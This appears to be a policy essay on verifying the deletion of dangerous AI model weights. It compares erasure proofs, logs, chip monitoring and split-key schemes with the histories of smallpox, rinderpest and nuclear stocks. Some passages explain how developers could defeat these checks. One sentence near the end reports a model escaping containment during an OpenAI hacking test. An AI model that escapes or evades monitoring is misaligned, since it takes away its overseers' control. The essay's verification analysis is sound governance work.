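A developer can prove that it has a model by running it in front of witnesses, but to prove that it has no copy, it would have to show them every drive it might have used, including drives they don't know about. In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper, Barnett (2026) argues that a country might be unable to convince others that it had deleted every copy even if it had. The best models with public weights take up only about a terabyte, and ordinary training puts copies of the weights on many chips at once, in addition to the saved checkpoints. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem.

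Audit records do not prove that every copy is gone. The system in *Unlearning at Scale* keeps evidence of each deletion of training data, but its developers point out that this does not show that backups, caches, checkpoints and other copies have also been deleted.

A search that finds nothing is some evidence that there is no hidden copy. Suppose Ash initially thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Elm has one, and inspectors would have a 20 per cent chance of finding it if it existed. If they find nothing, Ash should lower its estimate only to about 26 per cent. To get below 10 per cent, Ash would need a search with about a 75 per cent chance of finding a hidden copy.

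### Proofs of secure erasure

It is easier to show that one particular device has been wiped. *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) describes a method for small devices. The verifier sends enough random data to fill the device's whole memory, then asks for it back. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that kept some of its old contents would not have room for all the new data. If the memory holds 100 digits and the device keeps ten old ones, it has to guess ten of the new ones, and its chance of guessing them all is one in ten billion.

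To save time, the device can return a short code calculated from the random data instead of the data itself. The calculation uses the last part of the data as its key, so the device cannot start calculating until all the data has arrived.

The proof holds only if the verifier knows how much memory the device has, nobody has altered its hardware, and the device gets no outside help during the test. A government that controlled its own hardware could violate the first two conditions by building a drive that reports two terabytes but holds four. A device connected to a network could violate the third by sending its old contents elsewhere and fetching them back afterwards.

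Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, tested seven such methods on three small devices with between 138 and 440 kilobytes of memory. The slower devices took several seconds. Time would not be a serious obstacle even for a two-terabyte drive, which has about 4.5 million times as much memory as the largest of these devices. At 250 megabytes a second, inspectors could fill the drive in a little over two hours and read it back in the same time.

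Some newer methods time the device's replies, because getting help from a distant computer would cause a noticeable delay. However, these methods give a weaker guarantee. In one example, the method proves that 90 per cent of an eight-kilobyte memory has been erased, with at most a one-in-a-thousand chance that a cheating device passes. If the same percentage applied to a 20-terabyte drive, the remaining tenth could hold an entire two-terabyte model.

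Gil-Pons and colleagues also point out that these methods are meant to remove malicious software, not to withstand a later laboratory examination of the memory. Inspectors could use them to clear the machines that trained a model before returning them to other work, but would still need to shred any drives that had held readable weights. Neither step would affect copies that someone had already made.

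### Witnesses, logs and whistleblowers

Foreign inspectors could watch the developer shred the drives. Beforehand, they could watch the model run and compare its file's fingerprint with the developer's records to confirm that the drives held the right model. This would prevent the developer from shredding blank drives instead, but not from keeping another copy elsewhere.

A complete record of every copy would help more. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes secure memory inside AI chips that keeps its contents without power and that only a trusted part of the chip can change. Such memory could record the chip's calculations in a form that the chip's owner could not forge. If similar records covered storage and networks, inspectors could match the record of each copy of the weights with a record of its destruction.

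The developer may not want foreigners to read the whole record. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a solution called cryptographic escrow. The developer encrypts the record and commits to it at the start, then reveals parts as trust grows. It can choose when to reveal each part, but it can't change the record after committing to it.

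These records would have to begin before training, so it is too late to start them for models that already exist. Even tamper-proof logs could miss a copy. Barnett warns that someone might recover the weights through a side channel, a physical trace, such as a chip's power use, that reveals information about the chip's calculations. This would be much easier for the developer than for a foreign spy, because the developer has the chips in its own building.

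Staff can report secret copies that don't appear in logs. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up whistleblower programmes and interviews with AI staff in less than a year. They suggest guaranteeing asylum to whistleblowers and holding the interviews in neutral places. If 20 people know about a secret copy and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 33 per cent. If only three people know, it is 6 per cent. Whistleblowers are therefore less likely to expose a hidden copy than a secret training run, because a training run needs a large team, while a single trusted employee could keep a copy on a drive in a safe.

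The three goals that Scher and Thiergart work through in their report are locating AI chips, checking that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and confirming that safety tests examined the right model. Proving that a model has been deleted is not one of them. They think the most promising way to keep track of a model's copies is to keep its weights inside a few monitored data centres, secured against the developer as well as outsiders. They want this work to start early because it may be the only chance to monitor how a model is used. Once a copy may have left these data centres, inspectors can no longer be sure that they are watching every copy.

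### Checking that nobody runs a hidden copy

A stored copy of a model does nothing until someone loads it onto chips. Barnett therefore argues that once a developer has created a catastrophically dangerous model, the minimum response is to monitor what the developer's chips run. This is harder than monitoring training, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

Some of the best ways to prevent secret training would not stop someone from running a hidden copy of the withheld model. Scher and Thiergart favour dividing data centres into groups of, say, 128 chips and tightly limiting how much data can pass between the groups. This makes large training runs inefficient, but each group could still run a finished model, including a hidden copy, without breaking the limit.

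Inspectors would need to know which model the chips are running. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests a method based on the electric current a chip draws. Earlier studies had distinguished training from other work with 97 or 98 per cent accuracy. The new method is trained only on the declared work and flags anything else, so it needs no examples of cheating. The operator could try to defeat it by doing forbidden work while inspectors record the reference pattern. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting inspectors read the code during that recording.

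They also expect a model to look much the same when it answers questions about sport as when it answers questions about hacking. By the same reasoning, a hidden model might be hard to tell apart from a permitted one with the same design. The two could easily share a design if the withheld model was a later version of a commercial one. False alarms are another problem. If a check wrongly flagged 2 per cent of honest chips, a site with 100,000 chips would produce 2,000 false alarms each time.

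Governments could combine several weak checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) arranges more than 20 mechanisms into six layers. It notes that testing a developer's public products would not reveal secret uses such as cyberattacks. If six independent checks each had a 20 per cent chance of exposing a hidden copy, together they would have a 74 per cent chance, roughly what Ash needed in the earlier example. In practice the checks would not be independent, because a copy on an unplugged drive would escape every check on chips. A rival developer has most reason to fear large-scale use of the copy, which chip monitoring could still make difficult.

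### A key that one honest party can destroy

A developer can make deletion more credible by sharing control of it. The developer encrypts the model and splits the key among several parties so that recovering the key requires every share. To delete the model, each party destroys its share. If at least one party does this, nobody can recover the key, even if all the others secretly keep their shares.

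Suppose the key is 11 and five parties hold the random numbers 3, 9, 14, 6 and 13. These add up to 45, which is 11 modulo 17. If the third party destroys its 14, the other four cannot recover the key by adding up their shares, because every key from 0 to 16 remains equally likely.

If any *t* of *n* shares can reconstruct a key, at least *n* − *t* + 1 parties must destroy their shares to make it unrecoverable. Deleting a 4-of-7 key therefore requires four honest parties, while deleting a 7-of-7 key requires only one.

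The cryptocurrency Zcash used this principle before its launch in October 2016. Its privacy system relied on public numbers calculated from a secret, and anyone who knew the secret could have created counterfeit coins undetected. Six people in different places each generated a fragment of the secret on a computer with no network connection. They calculated the public numbers together, passing data to and from these computers on DVDs, and then destroyed their fragments. Users had to trust only that at least one of the six had been honest.

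In 2018 a cryptographer at the company behind Zcash found that coins could be counterfeited even after the secret was destroyed, using extra values in the ceremony's public transcript. The company fixed the flaw that October and disclosed it in February 2019. A developer that destroys a key could similarly overlook something in its logs or backups that makes the model easier to recover.

A more basic difference is that nobody ever held the complete Zcash secret, whereas a model's weights normally exist in readable form on thousands of chips during training. One honest party is enough only if no readable copy has ever existed outside hardware that all the parties trust. The developer would have to train the model inside such hardware and encrypt every checkpoint from the start, and the hardware would have to resist side-channel attacks.

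Requiring every share also makes it more likely that the model will be lost by accident. If each of five parties has a 5 per cent chance of losing its share, the chance of losing the model is about 23 per cent. Each party could reduce this risk by splitting its share among three vaults so that any two can restore it. If each vault has a 5 per cent chance of losing its piece, the chance of losing the model falls to about 4 per cent.

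### Irreversibility in nuclear disarmament

A country that has built nuclear weapons will always know how to build more, so disarmament experts call a step irreversible if undoing it would be slow, expensive and easy to notice. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles while inspectors from the other side watched. But the treaty let each country first remove the nuclear devices and guidance equipment, which were among the most valuable parts.

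South Africa dismantled its six nuclear weapons before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and revealed in 1993 that they had existed. International inspectors compared the operating records of its enrichment plant with the uranium the country still had, and found no sign that any was missing. This worked because a plant can produce only so much uranium. Copying a model uses up nothing that inspectors could measure, so they couldn't use the records of a training run to work out how many copies there are.

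North Korea's case shows that staged destruction can be poor evidence of disarmament. In June 2008 it blew up the cooling tower of its Yongbyon reactor in front of television cameras, and the United States helped pay for the demolition. In 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a uranium enrichment plant it had built in secret, and in 2013 it restarted the reactor with a different cooling system. North Korea could manage without the tower fairly easily, and destroying it revealed nothing about the secret plant. A video of a developer shredding its drives would likewise not show whether it had kept copies of the model elsewhere.

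### Whether sealing a model commits its owner better

If nobody can check that a model has been deleted, two countries might do better to seal their models under keys that neither controls alone. Inspectors could check the seals regularly, but a government willing to hide a copy before deleting a model could also hide one before sealing it.

Sealing may still reduce the temptation to cheat. A government that expects to get its model back has less need for a secret copy as insurance. If its rival cheats, it can also respond within days instead of spending months on retraining. Suppose this changes the scores for a surprise by Elm from −90 to −20 for Ash and from 30 to 5 for Elm. Ash can then accept a pause if it thinks the chance of Elm cheating is below 33 per cent, up from 10 per cent. Elm also does better by staying honest, which scores 10.

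These gains depend on letting the victim unseal its own model quickly, which makes the pause more fragile. A false alarm could lead both sides to unseal dangerous models within days. If both had deleted them, retraining would take months, giving diplomats time to find the mistake.

The terms for leaving an agreement also affect the comparison. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines weapons and environmental treaties, none of which sets conditions under which the whole treaty stops applying. Their exit terms deal mainly with countries that want to leave early. Early withdrawal can cause lasting disputes. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, changed its mind before the notice period ended, and withdrew again in 2003. Many other members still do not recognise the withdrawal.

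Finke recommends a five-year term for an agreement that limits the computing power used in training. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could leave early in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest any frontier data centre has been built so far is about four months, so members would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement started to build one.

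Finke proposed the notice period for training, but it could also apply to opening a sealed model. A country could then run its model about four months after giving notice. If it had deleted the model and could not start retraining until the notice ended, it would need about seven months in all with 100,000 chips. With only 10,000 chips and the original methods, it would need more than three years.

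The lock would have to enforce the notice period. Foreign holders of the key's parts could withhold them until the four months were over. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes another option, secure hardware with an accurate clock that controls what AI chips may do. This hardware would have to withstand an owner who openly tries to disable it, or the owner could abandon its promise about future use at any time.

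Finke also warns that conditions that are easy to verify often measure the real risk poorly. For example, an unbroken seal does not rule out a hidden copy. But Finke thinks a country is more likely to break an agreement that leaves it too little freedom. A lawful way to recover its model might keep a nervous government from cheating, even though, in Schelling's terms, the government would keep the option that worries its rivals.

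Sealing is probably the better commitment when countries still have large numbers of chips, because deletion would delay them by only a few months and a well-enforced notice period can give a similar warning. Deletion is better under strict chip limits, where retraining would take years, if governments can also make hidden copies hard to use.

Governments could encrypt each model with a key split among the parties, so that opening it requires every share. Any party could then permanently delete the model by destroying its share. But any party could block an emergency opening by withholding its share, so a country that cheated could stop its victim from responding. The United States is also unlikely to let China destroy an American model unless it gets the same power over a Chinese one.

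## What happened when other dangerous materials were destroyed or kept

The United States and Russia have each kept frozen smallpox virus for decades, under World Health Organization (WHO) rules. In 1996 the WHO's member states decided to destroy these stocks, but both countries still have them. One of Häggström's readers suggested that Anthropic keep a dangerous model the way laboratories keep smallpox.

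Three smaller cases turned out differently. British scientists destroyed their samples of a cattle virus, rinderpest, but kept its genetic sequence. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) kept a poison after the president had ordered it destroyed. South Africa took its atomic bombs apart but kept the uranium.

| | Smallpox | Rinderpest in Britain | CIA shellfish toxin | South African bombs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
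| Who decided | WHO member states, which voted for destruction and then postponed it | The institute, under an international policy | The president, but CIA staff kept the toxin | The government |
| What remained | Live virus at two laboratories | The sequences, and samples in other institutions | About 11 grams | Enough uranium for several bombs |
| Who checked | WHO inspectors, every two years | Countries report their stocks each year | Nobody, until 1975 | International inspectors |
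| What leaked or went missing | A fatal laboratory infection in 1978, and six forgotten vials | Nothing known | The whole stock, for five years | Nothing, despite a break-in |
| How hard it is to make again | A related virus took six months and $100,000 | Possible from the sequence | Slow extraction from shellfish | Much easier with the uranium than without it |

### How smallpox came to be in only two laboratories

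Smallpox killed 300 million people in the twentieth century according to Asher (2026), in *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*, or 400 million according to Meyer, Ehmann and Smith (2020), in *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era*. The disease was still endemic in 33 countries in 1967, when the WHO stepped up its vaccination campaign, according to Moss and Smith (2021), in *Research with variola virus after smallpox eradication*. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980.

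By then the most likely source of a new outbreak was a laboratory. An infection at a London laboratory in 1973 had led to two deaths. In August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, caught smallpox and died a month later. She worked one floor above a laboratory that studied the virus. A government inquiry concluded that the virus came from that laboratory, but nobody has established how it reached her. Parker's mother also caught the disease but survived. Henry Bedson, who ran the laboratory, killed himself. His smallpox work had been due to end within months, because the WHO wanted fewer laboratories to hold the virus.

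The WHO persuaded other laboratories holding smallpox virus to destroy their samples or hand them over. According to *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections*, 75 laboratories had the virus in 1975, but by 1984 only two did, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and a laboratory in Moscow. Russia later moved the Moscow stock to Vector, a research centre in Siberia.

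The Soviet Union, one of the two custodians the WHO entrusted with the smallpox virus, may have been secretly preparing to use it as a weapon from the start. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of the Soviet biological weapons programme, said that the country turned smallpox into a weapon after expanding its research in the 1980s. Meyer and colleagues caution that very little is known about this work.

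### Thirty years of postponement

In 1986 a WHO committee discussed how to give up the virus without giving up research. Scientists could copy its genes into bacteria, where they would stay inactive, and study those instead. Researchers published complete genetic sequences of the virus in the early 1990s. In 1994, as *Modulating Vaccinia Virus Immunomodulators to Improve Immunological Memory* recounts, the committee recommended destroying all remaining stocks. The World Health Assembly, in which the WHO's member states vote, agreed in 1996 and set a date of June 1999. It then changed its mind repeatedly:

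- In 1999 it postponed destruction until 2002 at the latest and set up a committee to oversee research on the live virus.
- In 2002 it let the research continue without setting a new date.
- In 2007 it asked for a major review by 2010 and for inspections of both laboratories every two years.
- In 2011 it reaffirmed its earlier decisions but put off choosing a date for another three years. Iran led the opposition to an American and Russian plan to set a date in 2016, according to MyJoyOnline's *Smallpox decision deferred again*.
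- In 2014 it again failed to agree on a date.
- In 2024 it endorsed keeping the virus for further research. It plans to review the question in 2029 or sooner, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*.

The Assembly therefore went from setting a date for destruction to endorsing retention in 28 years. That is still its position.

### The arguments for keeping and destroying the virus

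Supporters of retention say that researchers need the live virus to develop drugs, tests and safer vaccines, especially since somebody else may have a hidden stock. They can point to tecovirimat, the first smallpox drug, which the United States approved in 2018, and to another that Russia approved in 2022. Neither would have existed by the original destruction date. WHO's *Progress reports* record that member states also credited the research with helping in emergencies caused by mpox, a related disease.

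Tecovirimat is weaker evidence for keeping the smallpox stocks than it looks. The animal tests that supported its US approval mainly used related viruses, so the drug might have reached patients without the stocks. In 2024, a trial in the Democratic Republic of the Congo found that it healed mpox sores no faster than a placebo.

Supporters of destruction reply that smallpox vaccines contain a different virus and that scientists can do much of the remaining work with the genetic sequence. Asher reports that a review commissioned by the WHO concluded in 2010 that the stocks served no essential public health purpose. *Remaining Questions about Clinical Variola Major* adds the political arguments that a hostile government could use the American and Russian stocks to justify its own weapons programme, and that if both countries destroyed them, the world would know that any new case was deliberate.

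The scientific case for keeping live smallpox virus had narrowed by 2019. *Smallpox eradication*, a commentary by the People's Health Movement, a network of health campaigners, reports that the WHO's advisory committee saw no need that year for the live virus in vaccine work beyond studies already approved. The committee was divided over whether diagnostic tests needed it, but still wanted it for drug research. In 2024 the World Health Assembly endorsed keeping the virus anyway, after mpox had spread around the world and given the research a new purpose.

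The committee that advises the WHO on whether to keep the smallpox virus also oversees the research that uses it. Its members may well be right about the science, but people who review proposals every year are likely to find another experiment worth doing. A panel that approves research on a sealed model would probably have the same tendency. A 2024 US study of smallpox preparedness did not address whether to destroy or keep the virus; the National Academies' *Public Release Briefing Slides Future State of Smallpox* list that decision as outside the study's scope.

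### Six forgotten vials

On 1 July 2014, a US Food and Drug Administration scientist taking an inventory of a cold storage room on the National Institutes of Health campus in Maryland found six vials of freeze-dried smallpox from the 1950s. The agency was about to move its laboratory, according to Pink Sheet's *Smallpox Discovery Prompts FDA Action Plan; Move To White Oak Unchanged*. The CDC tested the vials and grew live virus from two of them.

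The smallpox vials had been in the building throughout the effort to gather the world's stocks in two places, and they were found because somebody had to empty the room. Nobody had hidden them, so no whistleblower could have reported them, and an honest official would have told the WHO that the building contained no smallpox.

Supporters of retention cite the Maryland vials as evidence that other stocks may exist. The discovery also shows that the official count can be incomplete, since destroying the virus in Atlanta and Siberia would have left these vials untouched.

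### Inspections after the American withdrawal

The WHO sends independent experts to each repository every two years, usually when the laboratory is shut down and decontaminated for maintenance. They assess whether the storage is safe but do not search the rest of the country for more virus. The CDC remains responsible for the American stock, according to an inspection report (WHO, 2017).

The United States left the WHO on 22 January 2026. In a March letter (US Senate, 2026), a group of senators asked the government whether it would still accept inspections and how it would check on Russia's stock. CDC staff had taken part in inspections of the Russian laboratory, and the senators feared that the CDC might lose this access. They also warned that Russia might feel free to ignore its own obligations.

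The next inspection of the CDC still went ahead in late April, three months after the withdrawal, and WHO (2026) found nothing that needed immediate correction. The Russian laboratory, however, does not appear to have been inspected since the United States left. An agreement to inspect sealed models would face similar risks if it depended on membership of a larger organisation that a government might leave for unrelated reasons.

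### Horsepox made from mail-order DNA

In January 2018 the virologist David Evans and colleagues at the University of Alberta in Canada reported making horsepox, a relative of smallpox. They had no sample of the virus, so they worked from the published sequence of a strain from a Mongolian horse and bought the DNA from a commercial supplier. The project cost about $100,000 and took about six months, much of it spent waiting for the DNA.

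Scientists had already made smaller viruses this way, but many had thought this family's genomes were too large and awkward. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* notes that many molecular biologists could follow the published method and that it would probably work for smallpox too.

The possibility of recreating smallpox weakens the case for destroying the official stocks as well as the case for keeping them. Meyer and colleagues point out that destroying the stocks can no longer rule out the disease's return. But governments have less reason to store the virus if they could make it again for an important experiment. Its sequences were already public in 1996, so the People's Health Movement is mistaken when it argues that destroying the stocks that year would have prevented the problem because nobody had sequenced the virus by then.

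The American company Tonix Pharmaceuticals paid for the horsepox work because it wanted to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Koblentz (2018), in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales*, found the scientific case weak and the business case weaker, since governments were already buying newer vaccines with good safety records. He argued that independent experts should have weighed the benefits against the risks before the work began. In practice, one company and one laboratory decided whether the world would be able to remake a virus like smallpox, while the Assembly was still discussing what to do with the two remaining stocks of smallpox virus.

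The US government and DNA suppliers responded by looking for ways to screen orders more strictly. Limits on chips would similarly restrict what someone needs to remake a deleted model.

### Rinderpest

Rinderpest, or cattle plague, killed 80 to 90 per cent of the animals in herds without immunity. In 2011 it became the second viral disease to be eradicated. Fournié, Beauvais and colleagues surveyed 150 countries for *Rinderpest Virus Sequestration and Use in Posteradication Era* (2013) and found that 44 laboratories in 35 of them still held the virus or samples that might contain it.

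The Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Organisation for Animal Health asked laboratories to destroy their samples of rinderpest virus or move them to approved sites. Scientists worried about losing historical data, so the two organizations offered "sequence and destroy", in which a laboratory records the virus's genetic sequence before destroying the sample. *Identifying and Reducing Remaining Stocks of Rinderpest Virus* describes this as an extra incentive for scientists to give up their samples.

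The Pirbright Institute in England had studied rinderpest since the 1960s and was one of the sites approved to keep the virus. Instead, it sequenced its samples (*Full genome sequencing of archived wild type and vaccine rinderpest virus isolates*) and destroyed them in 2019. By 2022, only 14 institutions were known to hold the virus (Budke, Pfeiffer and colleagues, *Sequestration and Destruction of Rinderpest Virus–Containing Material 10 Years after Eradication*, 2022).

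Rinderpest stocks shrank without a worldwide vote on a single destruction date. Each laboratory could act alone, and keeping the virus's genetic sequence made destroying the samples easier to accept. The virus also had less military value than smallpox, which probably helped. But the virus can be recreated from its sequence, and *Transboundary Animal Diseases, an Overview of 17 Diseases* warns that the advances that made destruction easier to accept may also have raised the risk of the disease's return.

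### The CIA's shellfish toxin

President Nixon ordered the destruction of America's biological weapons in November 1969 and extended the order to toxins in February 1970. The CIA had its own stock, including a nerve poison from shellfish, at Fort Detrick, the army's biological research centre in Maryland.

The army told its laboratories at Fort Detrick to list everything they had. Nathan Gordon, the head of the CIA's chemistry branch, had the toxin moved to an agency storeroom in Washington. He later told the Senate committee investigating the intelligence agencies that nobody had told him of an instruction to destroy it. Richard Helms, the agency's former director, called the episode "an aberration", according to Time's *Of Dart Guns and Poisons*.

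Five years later, CIA staff reviewing old projects wondered what had happened to the stock. People familiar with the project thought somebody had destroyed it, but the CIA found no record of this. It searched its storerooms and found about 11 grams of shellfish toxin and a little cobra venom. The Church Committee held public hearings in September 1975, and its *Intelligence Activities* (1976) reproduces them. Gordon testified that his branch had accepted 5 grams, less than half of the toxin the CIA found.

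The toxin was hard to replace because chemists had to extract tiny amounts from large quantities of shellfish. That gave the people who had worked on it a reason to keep it. Engineers who have spent a year training a model may also want to keep it. They could hide it as easily, because a solid-state drive that can hold a two-terabyte model weighs about nine grams.

### South Africa's uranium

International inspectors accounted for the uranium from South Africa's six bombs, but the country still stores it at the Pelindaba nuclear research centre, west of Pretoria. CBS News reported that there was enough for about a dozen bombs. South Africa destroyed the weapons but kept the enriched uranium, which had been the slowest part of the programme to produce. Alder, the imaginary laboratory, did much the same when it deleted its model but saved the previous day's checkpoint.

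Shortly after midnight on 8 November 2007, four armed men cut through Pelindaba's fence, got past an electrified wire and switched off some of the alarms. They entered the emergency control centre and shot an employee. A second group cut through the fence elsewhere. Both groups fled after a fireman fought back and a colleague called for help. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *The assault on Pelindaba*, they took only a mobile phone, which they soon threw away.

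UN News' *No evidence of risk at trespassed South Africa nuclear plant* (2008) reported that International Atomic Energy Agency experts visited the plant and found no evidence that the intruders had threatened sensitive nuclear areas. South Africa told American officials that the intruders were ordinary criminals, but Al Jazeera's *Spy Cables* reported on leaked intelligence documents that blamed China. The United States and South Africa have argued ever since about whether the uranium is safe.

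American sites have had similar failures. In 2012 three peace activists, one of them an elderly nun, cut through three fences at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, which stores about 400 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. They had time to paint slogans on the building before guards arrested them (Institute for Security Studies, *Why is Pretoria so jealously guarding its fissile material?*). In both cases the outer defences failed, but the intruders never reached the uranium. A vault for model weights should likewise not depend on its outer defences.

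### Where the comparison with model weights breaks down

The WHO could cut the number of smallpox laboratories from 75 to two by collecting samples, because a laboratory that sent its last vial to Atlanta no longer had the virus. A developer that sends its model weights to a custodian sends a perfect copy and still has the original, so collecting weights would achieve nothing unless each developer also erased its own files. Inspectors would then have to prove that no copy remained.

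Weights are also harder to find. Enriched uranium gives off radiation, and smallpox samples are usually labeled and kept in a freezer. An encrypted model can be stored on an ordinary drive in a desk drawer, and an inspector who plugged in the drive would see only data that looks random.

The strongest argument for destroying smallpox is that a single mistake with the virus can start an epidemic. Parker was probably infected without handling it. This argument hardly applies to stored weights, because an encrypted file can't infect anyone. The closest equivalent is a model escaping while researchers are running it, as happened during OpenAI's hacking test in July. The Birmingham laboratory was also doing research when the virus escaped, so the case is better evidence about the risk of running a model than of storing one.

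Smallpox becomes more dangerous the longer a decision about it is postponed. Countries stopped routine vaccination decades ago, so fewer people are immune each year and an outbreak would do more harm now than in 1980. Delay normally makes a model less dangerous, because other developers catch up and people improve their defences. In a strict worldwide pause, though, other developers would not catch up, and the comparison with smallpox would be closer.

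Sequencing the smallpox virus and then destroying the stocks has no exact counterpart for an AI model either. The smallpox genome has about 186,000 letters and would fit in a file of less than 50 kilobytes, but someone with that file would still need a laboratory and considerable skill to make the virus. A complete description of a model's weights is the weights, so a developer that kept one would still have the dangerous model. The nearest equivalent is to delete the weights but keep the training data and code, which would give back a similar model only after another expensive training run.

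Retraining a deleted model costs far more than making a virus. If retraining costs $500 million and that cost falls to a third each year, it would take almost eight years to reach the $100,000 it cost to make horsepox. Deleting a model could therefore achieve more than destroying the smallpox stocks would today, at least for a few years.

### Lessons that still apply

Under the Assembly's rule, the laboratories could keep the virus whenever member states failed to agree on a date for destroying it. A group that holds the key to a withheld model should do the opposite and let the key expire unless its members vote to renew it, so that disagreement leads to deletion. The members might still renew it every time, as the Assembly might have done under such a rule, but they would have to take responsibility for each renewal.

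The United States and Russia held the virus and had the most influence over its fate. Neither had to persuade anyone to let it keep its stock, because nobody could take it away. A developer or government with sole control of a model would be in the same position. Splitting the decryption key among several holders would change this, because any group of them large enough to block decryption could make the model unusable.

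Nixon's order was clear, but five years later nobody at the CIA could say whether anyone had carried it out. The case suggests that an order to delete a model should name the person responsible for each copy, cover contractors and other agencies, and require a signed record of every erasure. Someone outside the project should then search for copies the staff missed.

Searches should also continue after the official deletion. The Maryland vials turned up because a laboratory was moving, and old checkpoints may turn up in the same way when a company closes a data centre or replaces its backup system. Staff need to know in advance whom to call and that they will not be punished for an honest discovery, because otherwise they may put the drive back without reporting it.

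Two sites have stored the smallpox virus since 1984, or for about 42 years, with no publicly known theft from either. This record is less reassuring about theft than it seems. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, 84 site-years without a known theft are compatible with a risk of up to 3.5 per cent a year at each site, which is 35 times the 0.1 per cent annual risk in the earlier examples. A thief would also have needed the skill to grow the virus from a stolen vial.
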